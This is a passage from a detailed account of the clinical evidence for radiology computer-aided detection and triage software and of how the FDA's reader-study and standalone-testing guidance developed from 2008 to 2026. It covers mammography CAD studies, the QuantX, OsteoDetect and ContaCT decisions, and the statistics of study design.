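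They also reported an AUC of 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. Their conclusion that the software made reading less accurate is their least secure finding. In the simplest ROC model, which assumes that radiologists' suspicion follows bell curves of equal width in women with and without cancer, both columns of the table correspond to an AUC of about 0.935. Radiologists at the seven clinics seem to have lowered their threshold for recall without getting worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The AUC gap comes from a model of all 43 clinics, 36 of which never had the software. The team adjusted for differences among women, radiologists and clinics, but only those they had measured.

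In an accompanying editorial, Ferris Hall called the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. William Poller, a breast-imaging specialist in Pittsburgh, was less convinced. He told Diagnostic Imaging that the software helps inexperienced readers most and that the study should have reported results by experience. Fenton's team had adjusted for experience but gave no separate results for novices.

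The drop in specificity was slightly larger when the team left out each clinic's first three months with the software, which suggests it was not caused by radiologists still learning when to ignore the marks. Differences between clinics may explain part of the change. Before adoption, the seven clinics recalled fewer women than the other 36, so some drift towards the average was likely. But their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, well past the 11.2% at the other clinics.

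The software was also changing. The FDA approved updates in January 1999 and April 2000 that reduced unnecessary marks, and R2 kept revising it after the study ended. Fenton's group therefore did a larger study running to 2006, with 90 clinics, 25 of which adopted the software. AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* reports that the detection rate fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000 mammograms after adoption, with no shift towards earlier-stage cancers. The fall may reflect changes in who came for screening, since software that only adds marks should not hide cancers unless radiologists search less carefully because they expect its help.

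Detection rates are an imprecise measure. If software brings diagnoses forward by a year, the rate rises in the first round of screening, but the next round has fewer cancers left to find. The rate can then return to near its old level even though women are diagnosed earlier.

### Studies that found a benefit

Several researchers asked radiologists to record a decision, look at the software's marks and decide again. Freer and Ulissey (2001) did this for 12,860 mammograms in a community clinic, and the number of cancers found rose from 41 to 49. In AuntMinnie's *Paper*, R2 claimed a 7.4% increase in cancers found, from 27 to 29, in a similar Stanford study of 8,682 women.

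This design credits the software with every cancer added at the second look. Some of those cancers might have been caught in ordinary reading, because a radiologist who knows the marks are coming may take less care over the first look. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice* describes a practice where radiologists credited the software alone with 9 of 341 cancers, yet the practice found 3.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both before and after installing it. The two results are compatible, because nine extra cancers would raise the rate only to about 3.3.

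A much larger study by the radiologist Matthew Gromet covered 231,221 examinations read by nine radiologists at Charlotte Radiology, according to Imaging Technology News (2008). They used the ImageChecker after a period in which two people read every mammogram. Diagnostic Imaging reported that sensitivity was 90.4% for one reader with the software, 88% for two readers without it, and 81.4% for the first of those two readers alone. In AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, Gromet concluded that the software offered a comparable benefit to practices that could not afford a second reader.

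Detection rates improved less than sensitivity. A single reader found 4.12 cancers per 1,000 mammograms without the software and 4.20 with it, while two readers found 4.46. Dividing each detection rate by its sensitivity gives the total number of cancers known to the researchers, which was 5.07 per 1,000 in the double-reading period and 4.65 in the software period. During double reading, the second reader found cancers that the first had missed, which lowered the first reader's measured sensitivity. The software period had no second reader to find such misses. This difference in counting may account for much of the nine-point gain in sensitivity.

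The best-designed study of the period was an English randomised trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). Most of the women had their films read both by two people and by one person with the software. Of 227 cancers in this group, two readers found 199 and one reader with the software found 198. This is good evidence that the software could replace a second reader in the English programme. Single reading without the software was the usual arrangement in the United States, but the trial had no such group, so it did not directly measure how much the software helped.

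### Lehman's study of digital mammography

Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison on digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, using newer software than in Fenton's first study. The study covered 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 clinics. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way.

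This study was large enough to give a useful estimate of the difference in sensitivity. Its published intervals imply a difference between roughly −5 and +1 percentage points, so a gain of eight points is very unlikely unless the women or clinics differed in ways the adjustments missed. The study did not show the increase in false alarms that Fenton found.

Lehman's team also looked at radiologists who had worked both with and without the software. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). They may have come to rely on the marks and passed over cancers that had none. But each radiologist read different women's mammograms with and without the software, and the interval nearly includes 1, which would mean no effect. The result is therefore a reason for concern, but not strong evidence that the software made radiologists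 miss cancers.

### The laboratory effect

A reader study can also mislead because radiologists behave differently in an experiment. David Gur and colleagues (2008) tested this with nine experienced radiologists. Each reread mammograms that they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of the nine had seen. The team enriched both sets with cancers and compared the decisions in the experiment with the original ones in the clinic.

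The radiologists did better on average in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = 0.035), and they differed less from one another in the clinic (P < 0.01). Gur and colleagues called this the "laboratory" effect. It could arise because no patient depends on the answer in an experiment, or because enrichment can cause context bias.

The finding is a reason not to quote a sensitivity or specificity from a reader study as if it described clinical work. It is weaker evidence about the difference between aided and unaided reading, which Gur's team did not test because they compared two settings. But if radiologists pay more attention to software marks when they know that cancers are common, a reader study will exaggerate the software's benefit.

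### What this means for the early approvals

In the published evidence for the three early products, none of the companies compared radiologists' cancer detection with and without the software. This evidence therefore does not support the common explanation that the disappointing results in clinics show reader studies failing to predict practice. The companies showed that the software could mark cancers that radiologists had missed, and assumed how radiologists would respond. Lehman's results suggest that this assumption was wrong for American practice, at least on the scale the companies projected. They do not show whether a fully crossed MRMC study would have given a better forecast.

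They also concern software that predates deep learning. Second Look, for example, filtered the image for bright specks and bright, roughly round patches, and marked many harmless areas. A system that learns from large numbers of images may produce marks that deserve more attention, a question for the later trials of current software.

The FDA was reconsidering its approach by March 2008, when it asked its outside advisers which study designs to accept besides Warren Burhenne's, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD vendors hope FDA hearings will clear approval bottleneck* (2008).

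## The FDA's reader-study guidance, 2008 to 2022

The FDA's Radiological Devices Panel, which met in March 2008, consists of radiologists, physicists, statisticians and other experts whose recommendations do not bind the agency. Companies were impatient for clear, consistent rules. Several told AuntMinnie that the FDA had neither approved nor rejected the CAD products submitted in 2007. The FDA took another four years to issue the guidance and has revised it twice since, but its advice on how to design a reader study has barely changed.

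### Two panels and a draft

The 2008 panel wanted evidence from human readers. Medical Device Daily reported that its acting chairman, the radiologist Leonard Glassman, summed up the panel's view of standalone testing as "necessary but not sufficient". According to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD* (2008), the panel also wanted makers of mammography software to test it with both sequential and concurrent reading. In sequential reading, the radiologist reads the images unaided before seeing the software's marks, while in concurrent reading the marks are available from the start.

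In October 2009 the FDA published two draft guidances for CADe devices, one on clinical studies and the other on the rest of a 510(k) submission, including standalone tests. The announcement, *Draft Guidances for Industry and Food and Drug Administration Staff* (2009), listed 11 sample questions for a planned FAQ section. One was whether the mix of readers in a study should match the mix among future users. The final clinical guidance has no FAQ section but covers several of the questions in its main text. On the mix of readers, the FDA advises only that they should represent the intended users.

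The panel met again in November 2009. Industry representatives and experts told it that the drafts were burdensome enough to kill innovation, according to FDAnews' *Industry* (2009). Stephen Vastagh of the Medical Imaging and Technology Alliance (MITA), the manufacturers' trade association, said that the FDA had not cleared or approved a new CAD product since October 2006, although companies had filed an estimated 10 to 20 applications. He blamed a minority of FDA staff for demanding clinical studies with nearly every submission, Medical Device Daily (2009) reported.

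The Gray Sheet's *No Clinical Data Needed For Some Computer-Aided Detection Devices* reported that the panel conceded that some new or modified products might not need a clinical study. Glassman, who had chaired the 2008 panel, joked that its chairman "should be executed" for having said that reader studies should be the primary analysis. Panel members roughly agreed that a company should have to run a clinical study if its new software found fewer true lesions in standalone testing. They were less sure about extra false marks and left the limit to the FDA.

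The FDA issued the final guidance on 3 July 2012. The agency had received six comments on the drafts, according to its *Guidances for Industry and Food and Drug Administration Staff* (2012). In response to the comments and the panel meetings, it clarified its advice on reusing test data and cut the section on studies after approval to a basic outline.

### The binding requirement and the later revisions

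CADe for mammograms was still in class III in 2012. By 2018 the FDA had approved 11 products in the group it then proposed to move to class II. The FDA reasoned in the Federal Register (2018) that false positives can lead to unnecessary biopsies and false negatives can delay treatment, and that a maker can reduce both risks by showing that readers perform better with the device. The special control, in section 892.2070 of Title 21, requires test results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". The control took effect in February 2020, and the section was still in the code in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Title 21*.

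The FDA also said that if a new device has the same intended use as its predicate but works differently, testing both on the same representative cases may be sufficient, without a reader study. The improvement in readers is then inferred rather than measured. The FDA cautions that the effect on a reader can depend on when the marks appear, what they look like and how many there are. The inference is safest when the two products show similar marks in the same way. The first CADe companies relied on a similar inference, which did not hold up well in American clinics.

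A commenter asked the FDA to require data on how these devices perform after sale. The FDA refused, saying that nothing in nearly 20 years had suggested such studies were necessary. Its 2018 proposal cited Fenton's and Gur's studies of mammography software in practice, but not Lehman's, which had found no gain in accuracy. The agency can still order a company to monitor a class II device after sale if certain legal conditions are met.

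On the day it published the new rule, the FDA reissued the guidance, limiting it to 510(k)s and linking it to the special controls. The revision of 28 September 2022 made minor updates to reflect a change in the device regulations, and the FDA still lists that version as final. Its advice on study design is almost word for word what the agency wrote in 2012, before deep learning changed the software.

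The scope of the guidance does not match that of the binding rule. The guidance also covers CADe for CT scans of the colon and lungs, which was already in class II under another regulation and which the 2020 order did not change. CADx, CADe/x and CADt are outside the guidance as device types, but the FDA still applies it to the detection part of a system that combines detection and diagnosis. The meaning of triage has also changed. In 2012 the FDA gave the example of software that identifies normal MRI scans so that no clinician has to read them, whereas today's CADt software is not allowed to remove any case from the queue.

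### What to compare the software with

A trial in the clinic is the most realistic study, but it may need an impractical number of patients if the disease is rare. The FDA therefore accepts a reader study on an enriched set of past cases as a "possible surrogate".

In either setting the FDA recommends an MRMC analysis, with confidence intervals that allow for variation among readers and cases and, where appropriate, for uncertainty about the true answers. It accepts designs that are not fully crossed, for example in a clinical trial where having several doctors read each patient's scan may not be feasible. The company should fix its hypothesis, endpoints, success criteria and analysis in advance, so that it can't try several analyses and report the one that worked.

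The usual control is unaided reading. If the company intends radiologists to use the software as a second reader, it could instead compare one radiologist plus the software with two radiologists. A direct comparison with the predicate is also generally acceptable in a 510(k). Only a comparison with unaided reading shows directly whether the software helps a radiologist who would otherwise work alone.

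In 2008 the FDA also asked the panel about a sham control, in which fake software places as many marks as the real software, but at random. This would show whether readers benefit from where the marks are or just from looking again. The final guidance does not mention sham software, though it allows other controls.

### Sequential and crossover reading

The FDA advises companies to test the software the way they intend clinicians to use it. For a second-reader product, that usually means a sequential study, in which readers may revise their first answer after seeing the software's marks. Because the two readings are minutes apart, a reader's day-to-day inconsistency hardly affects the comparison.

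The design has two weaknesses. The aided result includes extra time with the images, which might have helped even without software. Readers may also make less effort on the first reading, which would exaggerate the software's benefit and may have happened in the early clinic studies that used this design. In 2008, Thomas Gwise, an FDA statistician, raised the opposite possibility, that readers might search harder than usual on the first reading to beat the software, which would hide some of its benefit.

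To discourage careless first readings, a company can randomly choose some cases that readers will see only without the software, and reveal which ones only after the first reading. Readers then have to treat every first reading as possibly final. The incentive is weak if only a few cases are chosen, and the guidance does not recommend a share.

For concurrent reading, the FDA suggests a crossover design. The company randomly divides the cases into groups A and B. In the first session, each reader interprets group A unaided and group B with the software. In the second, the conditions swap.

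This cancels differences between sessions. Suppose the software adds five percentage points to sensitivity and practice adds three in the second session. The measured gain is eight points in group A and two in group B, which averages to the correct five. But readers are less consistent across two sessions than within one, so the estimate is less precise.

A reader who saw the software mark a tumour in the first session may remember it when reading the same case without the software in the second, which makes the software look less useful than it is. The FDA therefore recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between readings of the same cases, though it cites no evidence for that figure. It adds that a longer gap may be advisable, but asks companies to support any shorter or longer gap with data.

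### Outcomes, scoring and training

The FDA recommends including a summary of the ROC curve, such as the AUC, in the primary analysis and using sensitivity and specificity as secondary endpoints. An AUC helps to distinguish better judgement from a greater willingness to call patients back. The clinics in Fenton's first study seem to have changed in their willingness to call patients back rather than in their judgement.

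The AUC can also improve without any benefit to patients. If the marks make readers more confident about cancers they would have acted on anyway, their ratings of those cancers go up and the AUC may rise too, but every decision stays the same. The FDA therefore advises collecting both decisions and ratings. The reader might first decide whether to recall the patient and then give a rating, perhaps from 1 to 100, that is consistent with the decision. But if the AUC is the only primary endpoint, a study can succeed while being too small to show whether the decisions improved.

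The company also has to choose what to count. If a patient has three polyps and the reader finds one, the reader gets full credit in an analysis by patient but only a third in an analysis by polyp. The FDA says the choice should depend on the device's intended use and its expected effect on care.

Scoring rules determine when a reader's mark counts as a hit. Suppose a reader draws a circle five centimetres wide that includes a one-centimetre tumour near its edge. This is a hit if the circle only has to overlap the tumour, but a miss if the circle's centre has to fall inside the tumour. A loose rule can therefore credit a reader who had a vague suspicion about half the breast. The FDA asks companies to fix the rule before the study starts and, if people judge the matches, to describe those people's qualifications and how they settle disagreements.

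The FDA recommends that readers learn how the device works and practise using the rating scale on normal and abnormal cases from outside the test set. It also wants a clinical justification for any special rules about revising a first reading. For example, a sequential study might forbid readers to withdraw a suspicious finding after seeing that the software has not marked it. The software then cannot lower sensitivity or raise specificity in the study, even if it would do so in a clinic where doctors ignored the rule.

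### Choosing cases and establishing the truth

The test cases should be independent of those the company used to develop the software. One acceptable method is to take consecutive eligible patients at each hospital, which prevents anyone from picking favourable ones. A company that uses foreign cases should explain why its results would apply to American patients, doctors and medical practice.

The FDA allows enrichment but advises companies to weigh the reduction in the number of cases needed against the bias it introduces. In a stress test, a company whose software looks for polyps of many sizes may include extra small ones, which are hard for readers. But the FDA recommends against choosing cases based on how the software performs on them. If a company selected tumours that its software had already marked, the selection would partly determine the result.

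When a panel of clinicians provides the reference standard, the company should report the number of clinicians, their experience, their instructions, the information available to them and the method used to combine their opinions. The panel members should not also be readers in the study. Otherwise, a reader who mistook a harmless shadow for a tumour could get credit for agreeing with their own mistake.

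### The biases listed in the appendix

The FDA's appendix names six biases that can affect a study of past cases. The examples here are illustrations.

| Bias | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The cases or readers do not represent the target population | All the readers work at one teaching hospital |
| Spectrum | Some types of patient or reader are missing | A mammography study has no women with dense breasts |
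| Imperfect reference standard | The reference standard gives some wrong answers | A panel labels a cancer as harmless |
| Verification | The analysis leaves out patients whose true condition nobody checked | Only patients who had a biopsy count |
| Reading-order | Memory of one reading affects another | A reader recalls where the software put a mark |
| Context | Disease is far more common than in practice, which changes readers' behaviour | Readers expect cancer in every second case |

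Verification bias can be large. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and doctors recall 80 of them, all of whom have a biopsy. If only one in ten of the patients they don't recall gets follow-up, that follow-up will find about 2 of the 20 missed cancers. A study limited to patients with a confirmed diagnosis would then report a sensitivity of 80 out of 82, or 98%, when the true figure is 80%.

The FDA also warns that readers may behave differently because they know their answers will not affect a patient, which is one possible cause of Gur's laboratory effect. Good design can prevent or reduce many of these biases, but readers will still know that they are reading archived cases.

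### Reusing test data

Confirmed cases are expensive, so companies want to reuse them. In 2009, Julian Marshall of Hologic, which by then made R2's software, complained that an earlier FDA document had limited each test set to a single use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA takes baby steps in reclassifying FFDM CAD systems*. The final guidance is more permissive, though the agency still discourages reuse.

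A company that reuses a test set may gradually fit its software to it. Suppose it tries 20 versions on the same 100 diseased cases, and each version has a true sensitivity of 85%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 91% by luck. Real versions tend to miss many of the same tumours, so the inflation would be smaller, but the company would still report too high a sensitivity in its submission.

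What the FDA suggests depends on what has changed. If the company has altered only the appearance of the marks, new readers who know nothing of the earlier results may be enough. If it has retrained the algorithm or built a new one, the FDA encourages it to collect new cases. A company that still wants to reuse old ones should take several precautions:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time, and retire images from outdated equipment.
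- Set a small fixed limit on how many times each case can appear in a test.
- Keep a firewall around the data, so that the algorithm's developers see only summary results.
- Log who used the data each time, under what conditions and with what results.
- Recruit new readers for every reader study.

The firewall alone would not solve the problem in the example, because a developer who sees only total scores can still choose the best of the 20 versions. The limit on reuse and the access log address this gap. The FDA wants the audit trail to include tests the company never reported to the agency, which would reveal the other 19 attempts.

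The company should also report results separately for reused and new cases. If the software does much better on the reused cases, it may have become tuned to them. With few cases in each group, the comparison will be imprecise, so finding no clear difference is only weak evidence against such tuning.

### Numbers of readers and cases

The FDA asks for a "statistical and clinical justification" of both the number of cases and the number of readers. The study should have enough statistical power to support the company's claims, and the readers should represent future users. The agency warns that a small group of readers with similar training may not be representative. It also invites companies to submit pilot-study results that support the design.

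The company needs enough cases in each subgroup, such as small tumours or a particular make of scanner, to report an estimate and a confidence interval. It needs enough for a statistically significant result only if it makes a claim about that subgroup. If it makes several claims, it should specify in advance how the analysis will adjust for them, because each extra statistical test adds another chance of a false success.

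This allows very imprecise subgroup results. If a reader catches 18 of 20 cancers in women with dense breasts, the 95% confidence interval for that reader's sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%. A company could report this result without claiming that the software works in dense breasts, but a hospital that serves many such women would learn little from it.

The guidance sets no minimum number of readers, cases or panel members, and no limit on the share of diseased cases. It doesn't discuss non-inferiority, and it gives no margin for an acceptable loss or minimum for a worthwhile gain. Its only numerical threshold is the four-week washout.

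### Whether the FDA should set minimums

The main argument for this flexibility is that radiology tasks differ too much for one set of numbers to suit them all. Robert Smith, an FDA medical officer, told the 2009 panel that the risks and benefits of CADe were "specific to device, organ and disease", while the draft was deliberately general. Disease prevalence can vary widely between settings, and readers may disagree far more about some kinds of image than others.

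The earlier sizing example supports this, since 10 readers and 200 cases were nearly enough to detect a gain of 0.05 in AUC but far too few for a gain of 0.03. If the FDA made those numbers a universal minimum, some companies would pay for more readings than they needed, while others would meet the minimum with a study that was too small.

Companies, however, cannot easily predict what reviewers will accept. The complaints of 2008 and 2009 show how costly that can be, though they predate any final guidance and came largely from an industry that wanted fewer clinical studies. The FDA offers a partial remedy by reviewing a company's protocol before the study begins, but this does not give other companies a public standard.

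Results are also hard to compare because each company chooses its own cases, readers and scoring rule. A gain of 0.04 for one product may be a greater achievement than a gain of 0.06 for another. In 2008 the FDA asked the panel about a standardised weighted analysis to adjust results for differences in the mix of cases. In the guidance, it instead asks for separate results by features such as lesion size, which helps comparison only if companies divide their cases in similar ways.

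Maryellen Giger, an imaging scientist at the University of Chicago, made a more ambitious proposal at the 2009 meeting. She wanted an independent institute to protect shared test sets and help set a minimum standalone sensitivity and a limit on false positives. This would have made it easier to compare algorithms, but not their effects on readers. The guidance does not provide for such an institute or set a minimum standard.

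The case for flexibility is strong for the numbers of readers and cases, because a statistician can calculate them once the company knows how large a difference the study needs to detect. It is weaker for the smallest gain that matters and the largest acceptable loss, which are clinical judgements that the FDA could publish for each common use, such as finding cancer on mammograms. Without published figures, two companies with software for the same task can set different standards for success and both report that they met them.

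## Triage software and algorithm-alone testing, 2017 to 2026

The FDA's CADe guidance did not cover software that scores a lesion or alerts a specialist. The first companies with such products used the De Novo route, and three decisions in 2017 and 2018 set the pattern for later evidence.

| | QuantX | ContaCT | OsteoDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | CADx | CADt | CADe/x |
| Task | Scores breast lesions on MRI | Alerts a specialist to a suspected blocked brain artery | Marks wrist fractures on X-rays |
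| Readers | 19 | None | 24 |
| Cases | 111 | 300 | 200 |
| Main endpoint | Gain in AUC | Sensitivity and specificity above fixed goals | Gain in AUC |
| Result | 0.052 or 0.049, depending on the method | 87.8% and 89.6% | 0.049 |
| Regulation that followed | 21 CFR 892.2060 | 21 CFR 892.2080 | 21 CFR 892.2090 |

All three FDA decision summaries cite the agency's CADe guidance, although it excludes these types of device.

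### The reader studies for QuantX and OsteoDetect

QuantX, from Quantitative Insights, scores a lesion that the radiologist has selected and displays similar lesions whose diagnosis is known. Its classification took effect on 19 July 2017 (Federal Register). According to the decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, 19 radiologists read each case without these features and then with them. Their average AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.758, a gain of 0.052 (interval 0.002 to 0.102).

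The study's success depended on how the statisticians drew the ROC curve. A smooth fitted curve gave a P value of 0.041. Joining the data points with straight lines gave a gain of 0.049 and a P value of 0.055, which is not significant. The protocol called for both methods but did not specify which would count if their results differed. The FDA concluded that the study had "marginally met" its endpoint, but the study would have failed if the company had committed to the straight-line method.

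The FDA listed other weaknesses, including thirteen cases taken from an earlier reader study of a similar device and training materials that gave the readers an optimistic account of the software's accuracy. The software's AUC was 0.86 on the cases used to develop it but 0.75 on the reader-study cases, which included many difficult ones. It fell to 0.71 when the software analysed the spots the readers had clicked on, so the software was about as accurate as the radiologists working without it. The readers could still have gained from using it, because an equally accurate second opinion can help if it errs on different lesions. At the rating that normally leads to a biopsy, sensitivity rose from 79.7% to 84.8%, but the interval for the change included zero.

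The evidence for OsteoDetect was stronger. Imagen Technologies recruited four clinicians from each of six groups, ranging from radiologists to emergency physician assistants. The 24 clinicians read all 200 cases with and without the software, at least a month apart. Their AUC rose from 0.840 without the software to 0.889 with it (confidence interval for the gain, 0.019 to 0.080), according to the decision summary on Innolitics.

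The summary also reports that sensitivity rose from 74.7% to 80.3% and specificity from 88.9% to 91.4%, and describes both changes as statistically significant. The intervals behind that claim were calculated as if the 2,136 readings of fracture cases (24 readers times 89 cases) were independent, an error that MRMC methods were designed to avoid. A correct paired analysis might still have found the changes significant, but the summary doesn't include one.

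In a separate test on 1,000 images, the software by itself flagged 92.1% of the images with a fracture. Clinicians using it caught only 80.3% of the cases with a fracture. The units differ, since a case contains two or three images, but the gap suggests that clinicians overruled many correct marks. The reader study's case mix is also odd for software meant for adults with a suspected fracture, because 36.5% of the cases were X-rays taken after surgery.

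The special controls that followed set no minimum gain, so an interval that starts at 0.002, like the one for QuantX, can be enough. According to the eCFR, the CADe/x rule also requires makers to test location accuracy if their software marks locations, and allows them to enrich the test set only to get enough cases from important subgroups. The FDA decided on OsteoDetect in 2018 but did not add this rule to the federal code until June 2025.

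### Why ContaCT needed no reader study

ContaCT checks CT angiograms, scans that show the blood vessels, for a blockage in a large brain artery. Doctors may be able to treat this kind of stroke by removing the clot if they act quickly. The FDA cited an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives the patient an average of 4.2 more days of healthy life. When the software detects a possible blockage, it sends an alert to a specialist's phone. The radiologist still reads the scan as usual.

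Viz.ai tested it on 300 scans from two US sites, about half of them with a blockage. Neuroradiologists set the reference standard by majority opinion. Sensitivity was 87.8% (interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and specificity 89.6% (83.7% to 93.9%), according to the decision summary on Innolitics.

The company did no reader study because the software gives no diagnostic output beyond the alert. The FDA considered how each possible result would affect the patient. If the software correctly flags a blockage, the specialist gets involved sooner. If it misses one, the radiologist finds the blockage as before. If it raises a false alarm, the specialist loses a little time checking the scan. By this reasoning, the software can speed up care but not make it worse, so its effect on a reader's diagnosis does not need testing.

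The argument depends on limits in the CADt rule, which bars the software from marking locations or removing cases from the queue and requires it to run alongside normal care. The FDA's product classification also restricts the information the software gives from its analysis to triage and notification. Without these limits, doctors might use the output as a diagnosis, and a reader study would be necessary.

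Viz.ai compared notification times to show that its software triaged cases effectively. Only 85 of the 300 cases had a hospital record of when the radiologist notified the specialist. In 44 of those, both the software and the neuroradiologists had identified a blockage. The average time from scan to notification was 58.7 minutes in ordinary care and 7.3 minutes with ContaCT, a difference of 51.4 minutes. The published interval for the difference, 36.3 to 58.7, probably contains an error, because it is not centred on 51.4 and its upper end is the same as the ordinary-care average. The spread of the data suggests an interval of roughly 39 to 64 minutes.

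The 44 cases leave out every blockage that the software missed. The FDA acknowledged this and judged the difference too large for the bias to matter. A rough calculation supports that judgment. If the missed 12.2% of patients waited the usual 58.7 minutes, the average wait for all patients with a blockage would be about 14 minutes, which is still about 45 minutes shorter than usual.

However, the time for ordinary care ran until a radiologist who had seen the blockage reached the specialist, while the time for ContaCT ran only until the software sent an alert, which someone still had to notice, open and check. The test therefore did not measure how much sooner treatment would start.

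### The 80% performance goals

ContaCT's sensitivity and specificity both exceeded goals that Viz.ai had set in advance, but the FDA blacked out those goals in the public summary. The lower bounds of the confidence intervals, 81.2% for sensitivity and 83.7% for specificity, are consistent with a goal of 80%, but also with 75%.

The 80% figure appears in records of later products. For Rapid LVO, another stroke product, Innolitics lists the criterion as a 95% interval with a lower end of at least 80%, for both sensitivity and specificity. For another triage product, it lists the goals as above 80% and the results as 88.8% and 87.2%. For Methinks CTA Stroke, Innolitics reports only that the results exceeded the goals, without stating the goals. These records contain no accuracy goal other than 80%, but they don't establish that every product had the same goal.

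Companies also set goals for speed. Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO* describes a product that had to send its notification within 3.5 minutes (210 seconds) and took 86 to 178 seconds. The goal limits computing time and involves no comparison with a hospital's usual delay.

The CADt rule calls for "an appropriate measure to estimate the clinical effectiveness" but sets neither kind of goal, leaving the choice of measure and threshold to each review.

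In a study of typical size, the sensitivity goal can determine whether the software passes. If the software flags 108 of 120 positive cases, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%. The lower bound meets a goal of 80% but not one of 85%.

| Goal for sensitivity | Flagged cases needed out of 120 | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 105 | 86% |
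| 85% | 110 | 34% |

The company could meet the higher goal with a larger study, since 180 out of 200 would be just enough. A good product would therefore need more test cases to meet a goal of 85%. That goal would also keep out a product with a true sensitivity of 83%, which could meet a goal of 80% with enough test cases. None of these records contains a reason for choosing 80% for a blocked brain artery, or for applying the same level to sensitivity and specificity when a missed stroke is so much worse than a false alarm.

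### Patients the software does not flag

In the example, the software misses 12 of the 120 patients. The FDA reasons that normal care will catch them, but the test does not measure whether normal care changes once the software is in use.

Triage software can lengthen the wait for a patient whose condition it misses by moving other patients ahead in the queue. Suppose the missed patient is fifth in line and each scan takes ten minutes to read. The radiologist would get to that patient after 40 minutes. If three flagged scans from further back move to the front, the wait becomes 70 minutes, even if all three are false alarms. In its ContaCT decision, the FDA identified delayed review of other patients' images as a risk and relied on testing and labelling to control it. ContaCT itself alerts a specialist without reordering the radiologist's list, so the risk is greater for software that does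 reorder it. A study would have to record waiting times for every patient, flagged or not, to measure the net effect.

Radiologists may also come to rely on the alerts and look less carefully at scans without one. A standalone test can't detect this because it has no readers, and neither can a time-to-notification analysis limited to correctly flagged patients. The FDA's ContaCT summary lists use of the output for diagnosis as a risk. The agency's later letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, addressed how doctors should use such products.

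### Standalone testing of CADe

The FDA covers standalone tests of CADe software in the companion to its reader-study guidance, last revised in September 2022.

It recommends reporting sensitivity together with the average number of false marks per case at every threshold the user can select, and counting false marks separately in patients with and without disease. A good study might use one test set enriched with difficult cases, to give enough information about small or unusual lesions, and another of consecutive patients from each hospital, to better represent ordinary work.

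As in a reader study, the results depend on what counts as a hit. One common measure divides the area shared by the software's mark and the true lesion by the total area the two cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. That is a miss if the rule requires 50%, but a hit under the rule used in the OsteoDetect standalone test, which required only one shared pixel. The FDA therefore advises companies to show how performance changes with the rule.

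A reference standard set by a panel is uncertain because three other experts might have outlined different lesions. An ordinary confidence interval ignores this uncertainty. One remedy the FDA mentions is to resample the panel as well as the cases, which widens the interval where experts disagree.

A company that hopes to skip the reader study by testing its software against the predicate might show, for instance, higher sensitivity and no more false marks. The FDA also recommends comparing where the two products put their marks. Two products that each find 80 of 100 lesions might have as few as 60 in common, and the 20 that only the new product finds may be ones that radiologists would have seen anyway. In that case, radiologists would benefit less from the new product even though the standalone scores were equal. In the guidance, the FDA says non-inferiority studies may suit some of these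 comparisons but gives no margin.

### The 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

In January 2025 the FDA published a much broader draft guidance, announced in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it applies to any device with at least one AI-enabled function and covers design, development, deployment and maintenance as well as the marketing submission. It therefore includes CADx, CADt and CADe/x.

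Its advice on performance validation includes reporting results by subgroup, stating the uncertainty of the estimates and testing repeatability. An overall figure can hide a weak subgroup. For example, software that catches 76 of 80 cancers on one make of scanner and 14 of 20 on another has a sensitivity of 90% overall but only 70% on the second make. The 70% is also imprecise because it is based on just 20 cancers.

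Repeatability is whether the software gives the same result when it analyses the same patient again under the same conditions. Suppose 100 patients with a tumour each have two scans a few minutes apart, and the software flags 90 patients each time but only 82 of them both times. Its sensitivity is 90% both times, but 16 patients get different results from their two scans. A company that tests each patient only once would not discover this, however many patients it included.

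The draft was still not final in April 2026, when Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, said the agency was working through the comments and planned to issue a final version (MedTech Dive, 2026). FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on the B-list, the lower of its two priority lists for the year to September 2026. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the guidance priorities for the following fiscal year, which suggests the document was still pending.

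### Software that measures

The FDA did add a binding rule for another kind of radiology software on 17 June 2026. Section 892.2055 covers machine-learning software that outlines or measures structures on an image and has a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker carry out planned updates without a new submission. The classification had applied since 24 February 2023, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* (2026), so the June order codified an existing decision.

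The maker must show with objective measures that the algorithm works as intended, but the rule does not require evidence that readers improve. The eCFR's examples of such measures include the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels have a Dice coefficient of 0.8. As with CADt, the rule gives no passing score.

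It is stricter than the older rules in one respect, because it requires the test data to be independent of the data used in training and development. The special controls for CADe, CADx, CADt and CADe/x do not state this requirement, although the FDA recommends independent data in its CADe guidance.

### Software that rules cases out

Some developers want software to go beyond triage and remove scans from the radiologist's list when it finds nothing suspicious. The current CADt rule forbids this. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each scan, so if software removed one, a human might never look at it. Many European countries have two radiologists read each mammogram, which makes trials of rule-out software easier to run there.

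With rule-out software, a patient gets a positive result only if the software and the radiologist both call the scan positive. Two formulas describe the combination:

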